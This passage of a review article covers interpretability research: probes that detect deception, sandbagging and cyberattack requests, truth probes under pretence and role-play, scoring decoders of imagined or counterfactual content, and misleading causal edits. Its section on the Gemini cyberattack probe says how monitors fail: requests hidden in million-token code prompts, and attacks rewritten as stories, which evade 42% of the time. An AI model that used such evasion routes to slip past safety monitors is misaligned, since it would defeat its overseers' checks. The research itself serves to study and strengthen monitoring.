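To avoid this, they had a language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe the contrast, and rate how likely it was to apply elsewhere. A probe that used the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging, which closed 78% and 25% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the one with the best components. The labels fit many contrasts equally well, but a description such as "withholds information" sounds more general than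 one about a particular kind of scene. The evidence comes from only one model and one training dataset, and the sandbagging probe is still weak.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose the directions before looking at the labelled data. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions along which the characters differed. The first direction cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. They did the same with five sycophantic characters and five blunt ones.

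They then described every response in ten other datasets by its position along the first three directions, and trained probes on those three numbers. When tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, most of these probes did better than probes that used all the activations. Some did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, as we would expect if the three numbers leave out quirks that are useful only within that dataset. Combining deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes trained on one behaviour work on the other.

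A similar ambiguity can lie in how a probe combines tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts hid a request among whole code repositories and were up to about a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of the requests in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones.

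In a short attack, much of the prompt is harmful, so "harmful on average" and "harmful somewhere" usually give the same label. In a long prompt, they can give different labels. If each of 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +3 and each of 900,000 tokens of code scores −1, the average is very close to −1, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

The researchers' chosen probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training a different probe on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. The chosen probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories or other natural-looking prompts. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

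Averaging over a whole sentence could also make a decoder miss imagined content. In Lindsey's experiments, when Claude was told to think about a word, the word's representation spiked at particular tokens, and averaging would dilute those spikes.

### When the prompt supposes something false

"True" can have two meanings under a supposition. If someone supposes that the Sun orbits the Earth, "the Earth moves round the Sun" is true in fact but false under the supposition. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factuality, or agreement with the world, from contextual truthfulness, or agreement with a context that can include hypothetical scenarios. In ordinary training data, a statement gets the same label under either definition.

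Schouten and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a school science question, supporting facts and a possible answer. They described the facts as correct in one version of the prompt and incorrect in another, for example by denying that New York is in the northern hemisphere. They then applied a truth probe trained on questions without supporting facts. For right answers, the average reading was 0.78 when they affirmed the facts and 0.59 when they denied them. For wrong answers, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41.

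The probe's reading therefore moved in the direction expected if it partly followed the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the facts with unrelated sentences or random characters, the reading changed by about as much as it had with the real facts. Probes trained with the facts present were more selective, but irrelevant text still had about half the effect of the real facts. So a shift in a truth probe's reading is weak evidence that a model has reasoned from a supposition, unless irrelevant text produces a much smaller shift.

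Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested more elaborate pretences on Gemma 3 27B. They trained a factuality probe on yes-or-no questions, using activations recorded as the model processed the answer. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers. The probe now tended to score false answers above true ones. Gemma's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, so the probe may have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give.

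The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, another form of mixed fitting. The new probe still reversed during a conversation in which a chatbot gradually claims spiritual powers and describes itself as a god. Wrong answers that fitted the conversation scored higher than correct ones, while readings for unrelated science questions barely changed. In a scripted argument about whether AI is conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. Training the probe to separate truth from the expected answer in one kind of pretence was not enough to make it do so in another.

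Openly fictional stories had much less effect. After a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the readings for questions about that topic hardly changed. The model may have kept the fiction separate from the facts, or it may have treated the later questions as being about the real world. Asking explicitly about the story would help distinguish these explanations.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that role-play usually changes truth readings little. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and gave it false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an aether. Training the model on questions answered in a figure's voice raised the readings for these statements by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores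 1. A deeper form of character training, based on a written description of the figure's voice and worldview, raised them by 0.12. Training that made a model broadly misaligned had a larger effect, raising the readings by 0.28 for statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. Prompting alone also changed the model's statements much more than its truth readings.

The two teams probed different text, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Lampinen and colleagues'. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly probed statements in the user's message, which the model was only reading, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed answers placed in the model's own reply, after a long conversation in which it had apparently already taken on the role. By then, a probe could easily fail to separate "true" from "what this speaker would say".

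The way a prompt presents a falsehood also matters. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), truth probes often rated a multiple-choice answer as true when it matched a false fact that researchers had given the model in its prompt or through training. Adding an instruction that encouraged the model to scrutinise its beliefs lowered these ratings more for facts from the prompt than for facts from training. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a related difference in the answers of the language model Minerva-7B, which tended to accept a falsehood that a question assumed, such as that London is the capital of France, but not one that the prompt stated openly before asking for the truth.

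Longer passages can change the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between activations for true and false completions in four models, first without a relevant passage and then with one. The two differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most similar in the middle ones. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned turned the direction more than passages that agreed with it. But the researchers measured the angle separately for each statement, so it includes variation specific to that statement, which a probe trained on many statements would average out. They also cite a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues in which probes trained on plain facts generalized to questions about a supplied passage and to summaries.

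None of these experiments compares a probe's readings inside and outside a false supposition that a model makes purely for the sake of argument. The closest ones involve denials, roles and stories, where the model may also be obeying an instruction, imitating a speaker or accepting a claim in the prompt as true. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe shows that a decoder can keep reading the ordinary facts while a model plays a character who rejects them. Reading what the model is supposing would require a different decoder, trained on cases where the supposition is false and the model doesn't say whether it is true.

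## Checking a read-out of something that never happened

Researchers can train a decoder on cases where a supposition is false, but they still need correct answers to score it against. For predictions and completed plans, events eventually provide those answers. But an imagined cup never appears, and neither does the unbroken cup there would have been if the robot had picked it up by the handle. Researchers can score readings of such content against a stand-in or a simulation, or they can change the content inside the system and watch what the system does.

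### Held, recalled and generated content

How much a good score against a proxy target means depends on where the imagined content came from. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three sources: people may hold in mind a picture they saw a moment ago, recall one they memorised before the session, or generate a scene from a word or description.

Held content has the most accurate proxy, because the person has only just seen the picture. But a good score is then weak evidence about imagining, since the decoder may be reading a leftover trace of the picture. The largest public EEG dataset on imagery has this problem, because participants saw the target picture for four seconds before every four-second imagining period. With generated content, the person never saw a picture, so the brain activity can't contain a leftover trace of one, but the researcher has no picture to compare the reading with.

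Recall falls between observing something and imagining something that never happened, because a recalled picture can be checked against the original. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, every reconstruction that researchers scored against an image was of a recalled picture. A decoder can score well on this comparison by recovering only the picture's category, so null-signal controls matter.

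A language model told to think about aquariums is closest to the first case, since the word stays in the prompt.

### Why more trials don't help

A proxy target tends to be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose the proxy is an instruction to imagine a cup 10 cm from the edge of a table, but a person always imagines it at 7 cm. An accurate decoder returns 7 cm on average, with a random error of about 2 cm on each trial. Averaging 100 trials cuts the random error to about 0.2 cm, but the average still differs from the instruction by about 3 cm. A second decoder that adds 3 cm to every reading would match the instruction on average, but it would overstate the distance the person imagines by 3 cm.

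For scores that measure distance, Zhang and colleagues give a limit on how misleading the proxy can be:

|distance from reading to proxy − distance from reading to content| ≤ distance from proxy to content

In the example, the right-hand side is 3 cm, and both decoders reach the limit. The accurate decoder has a measured error of 3 cm and a true error of zero, while the other has a measured error of zero and a true error of 3 cm. In practice, the researcher can't calculate the limit because they don't know where the person imagined the cup.

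Such a limit does not hold in general for scores based on similarity, such as choosing which of two pictures is the better match. If the two pictures show the cup at 10 cm and at 5 cm, the accurate decoder's readings are closer to the wrong picture about 60% of the time.

The bias also varies with how well people imagine, how the researcher cues them and where the content comes from. If people with weak imagery tend to imagine something less like the cue, a decoder will score lower on them even if it reads their imagery equally well.

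One way Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring generated content is to ask a person to imagine a new combination of familiar parts, such as a red circle above a blue square. A computer can then draw the combination as a reference, although nobody has seen it before. The drawing is still a proxy, since the person may picture a smaller circle, but a decoder can't succeed by reading a memory of the combination.

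People could also draw or describe afterwards what they had imagined, although this depends on their memory and skill. Or they could imagine the same thing several times, and the researcher could check, without a target picture, whether one person's readings resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. However, a decoder fitted separately to each person might produce similar readings just by making the same errors each time, so the researcher should also compare these readings with the same person's readings for other cues.

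### What would have happened in the same current

A strict counterfactual has a definite right answer, but nobody observes it. *Counterfactual World Models* uses the example of a boat pushed by a hidden current. After arriving, the crew might ask where the boat would have ended up if they had chosen a different heading in the same current.

The paper proves that a world model trained only on records of what happened is not enough to answer this, however large or accurate it is. Suppose the current makes the boat drift by between 0 and 1 metre, with every distance equally likely, and let *U* be the drift on heading A. The drift on heading B would also have been *U* in one possible world, but 1 − *U* in another.

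In both worlds, each voyage follows only one heading and the drifts on either heading are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, so the records look the same. But a boat that drifted 0.9 metres on heading A would have drifted 0.9 metres on heading B in the first world and 0.1 metres in the second.

A model that predicts the average drift returns 0.5 metres in both worlds. A model that generates many possible outcomes has the same problem. It might infer a hidden number from the actual voyage and reuse it for heading B, but nothing in the records ensures that this number stands for the same current on both headings. Reshuffling the numbers for heading B alone would change the counterfactual answers and leave every ordinary prediction as accurate as before.

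The researchers therefore add an assumption about physics, which leads to a simple correction:

estimate for the other action = observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken)

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres east if it heads east, and 10 metres north if it heads north. The boat heads east and ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres north. The correction adds the unexpected 3 metres north to the prediction for heading north, so its estimate is 13 metres north.

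This correction is exact if the current adds the same push on every heading. It is nearly right over short periods when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, because each can affect the other only by first moving the boat. In the second world above, the correction would give 0.9 metres instead of 0.1, and nobody could detect the mistake from the records.

The researchers tested the correction in simulators that can replay a moment with the same disturbance but a different action. They fitted decoders on observed frames to read physical quantities such as joint angles, then applied them to the world models' predictions. On four simulators, the uncorrected readings explained 38% to 46% of the variance (R-squared) in the true counterfactual outcomes. With the correction, the same world models and decoders explained 86% to 96%. On a fifth, which simulates an underwater vehicle,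 the correction needed sixteen times as much training data to reach 90% to 94%.

Copying the observed outcome explained only 7% to 44% of the variance on the first four simulators. Replacing the observed outcome with outcomes from other disturbances gave −15% to 6%, where a negative figure is worse than always guessing the average. The improvement therefore depends on what the actual outcome reveals about the actual disturbance.

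The correction fails when a disturbance changes how strongly a command acts, as a worn motor does. In a simulated robot hand with such a fault, the corrected readings scored about −12%, compared with 41% to 42% for the uncorrected ones. The correction can also fail when a small push determines whether two objects touch.

### What a perfect decoder would read

Better decoding would not have closed most of the gap. On the same four simulators, a predictor that knew the true physics but not the actual disturbance explained only about 50% of the variance. A perfect decoder applied to the boat's world model would return 10 metres north, a general prediction for boats that head north, but the right answer for this voyage is 13 metres. Someone who scored the decoder against a replay of the voyage would mistake the 3-metre difference for a decoding error.

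The corrected estimate doesn't show that the model represents the counterfactual either, because researchers calculate it from three readings, one of the observed outcome and two of predictions. It can still help with planning. When the researchers used corrected predictions to find the action that would have reached a goal, they succeeded in 35% to 69% of events, compared with 14% to 23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome.

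The obstacle is the training data, not neural networks themselves. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small networks on lists of number pairs that follow the rule *y* = β*x* + *u*, where *u* differs for each pair. In each prompt, they picked out one pair and asked what *y* would have been for another *x*. If β is 2 and the pair is *x* = 3 and *y* = 7, then *u* must be 1, so the answer for *x* = 5 is 11.

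A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) was trained on correct counterfactual answers and, with enough pairs in the prompt, came close to the lowest possible error. To do so, it had to work out the *u* of a particular pair and reuse it, so a decoder might find a real counterfactual to read in such a network. Large language models are harder to classify because their training text contains many statements about what would have happened, but few that anyone could check.

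### Changing the content and watching the behaviour

Researchers can test a reading that has no target by intervening. Suppose a decoder indicates that a robot plans to put a cup on the left shelf. The researcher writes down what the robot should do under each plan, then replaces the activity that the decoder reads with activity from a trial in which the robot planned to use the right shelf. If the robot now puts the cup on the right shelf, the edited activity can affect its choice. The robot never has to carry out the original plan, because the test relies on what it does after the edit. Bush and colleagues used this approach to send their Sokoban agent along the longer route.

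The test is stricter if the prediction also covers what should stay the same. For example, the robot should still carry the same cup and grip it as firmly as before. When Tiwari and colleagues removed components from a language model, they also checked that its output remained coherent.

Sometimes the edit fails because of how the researcher fitted the decoder. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares decoders fitted only to minimise error with decoders fitted with an added penalty on large weights. The first kind read their targets well, but editing activity along their directions didn't have the right effect. Edits along the second kind's directions mostly did, once the researchers had used intervention results to choose the size of the penalty. A failed edit may therefore mean that the decoder's weights are unsuitable, even if the system does use the content.

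When decoding plans, researchers also have to rule out that the information serves some other purpose. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model may carry information about later events in a story because it helps to predict the current words. The study therefore separately measures how well future events can be decoded and what happens when researchers steer the model towards them.

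### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can produce exactly the right behaviour through a route that the system doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged:

hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first holds a copy of the input that nothing uses. The second is always 0, but it would affect the output if it changed.

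Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in activity from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5. The edit achieves this without changing the third unit, which normally determines the output. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, an unused copy, and passes it to the output through the second, which is normally silent.

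Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model continues with "Mary". They copied activity from a version with the first two names swapped, which should push the model towards "John". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying activity along it has the intended effect.

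They tried this in one processing layer and in the residual stream, which carries the running total of the layers' outputs. In the table, 100% means the edit completely removed the model's average preference for "Mary".

| Activity copied | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
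| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, with the corresponding part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but copying a single direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared without the part of the direction that later steps can't read, as expected if the edit worked like the one in the tiny network. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, and further experiments supported the view that GPT-2 uses it.

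Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such cases reflect how networks spread information across units. They also show that removing the unread part can make a good direction look bad. In the tiny network, the same test applied to the third unit alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

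The misleading direction does slightly better by that calculation, at 2.6. If the researcher instead rescales what remains of each direction to full length, both give 5. So neither version of the test can identify the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this case, because describing the same hidden layer with different axes swaps their roles.

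The teams also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard an edit that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, given that the model gets 91.6% right without it. Makelov and colleagues consider that measure too strict, because several parts of a network can each contribute to an answer without deciding it alone.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend a more general check, which is to compare any learned edit with copying the whole state at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state moves an answer by 10 units and one part moves it by 30, the rest must pull it back by 20.

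In one small model judging a film review, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when researchers trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input rather than to produce larger effects. By this standard, GPT-2's layer is a poor candidate for where the information is located. The residual stream is a better one, though the learned direction's extra 17 percentage points may come from its training.

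### Planting the wrong route on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which successful edits worked through an unusual pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen (2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, but an edit could activate them. Switching the pathways off then showed which edits had depended on them.

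In a task that involved choosing between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful edits found by distributed alignment search relied mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual units outside their usual range. The method is optimized to change the answer by any route, so it will use such a pathway if one exists.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) had already found that edits often push activity away from anything the network produces naturally, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. On the pronoun task, edits whose success depended on a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others, so distrusting the least natural edits would be a poor way to catch them. Two common measures of unnaturalness had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46 for spotting these successes.

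Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen had more success with a test on later units in the network. They restricted these units to the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect remained. The test identified the misleading successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed units out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range.

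In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range activity. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did when the researchers kept the edits away from the directions the model normally uses. Ordinary edits may therefore rarely use unusual routes, but the test would miss many unusual routes whose activity stays in range.

### Narrowing the explanations in one model

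Yang Liu and Yuming Chen combined several of these checks on a world model that tracks two discs moving and colliding in a box. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), they asked what would have happened if one disc's velocity had been different at a certain moment.

The researchers first gave the model an observation with the new velocity and let it predict what followed. This resembles a within-condition baseline because it shows how well the model predicts the altered future when it learns of the change through an observation, as usual. They then returned to the original state and edited its 192 hidden numbers once, along only four directions. The model ran for 12 steps without further observations or corrections, and the simulator supplied the true altered path.

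Leaving the state unedited tested whether the original prediction was already close to the altered path. Random edits tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and edits intended for a different change tested whether the effect was specific. The velocity edits passed these tests, and the result held in at least two of three newly trained models. Edits to a disc's position failed the specificity tests.

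(This is an easier problem than the boat's. The simulated physics has no hidden disturbance, and the model's training included altered trajectories.)

Suppose a researcher now adds a velocity decoder trained on ordinary observed states and applies it just after the edit. Its reading and the disc's predicted path can agree or disagree:

| Decoder reads the new velocity? | Model predicts the new path? | Next check |
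|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Do random edits, or edits for other changes, have the same effect? |
| Yes | No | Does the model predict the new path from an altered observation? |
| No | Yes | Does a decoder trained on edited states work? |
| No | No | Does either the decoder or the model respond correctly to an altered observation? |

In the second row, if the model predicts the new path from an altered observation, the edit has probably changed activity that the decoder reads but the model doesn't use for velocity. If the model fails to predict the path even then, it can't predict this future, and the decoder may be working properly. In the third row, if a new decoder succeeds, that would suggest the edited state represents velocity in a different code from observed states.

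The first row is the most encouraging, but it could have other explanations. The edit may have worked through an unusual route, so the researcher should compare it with copying in the whole state that the altered observation produces. The decoder may also be reading the disc's position a moment later instead of its speed. Mixed-context fitting can distinguish the two if the training examples include discs that reach the same place at different speeds.
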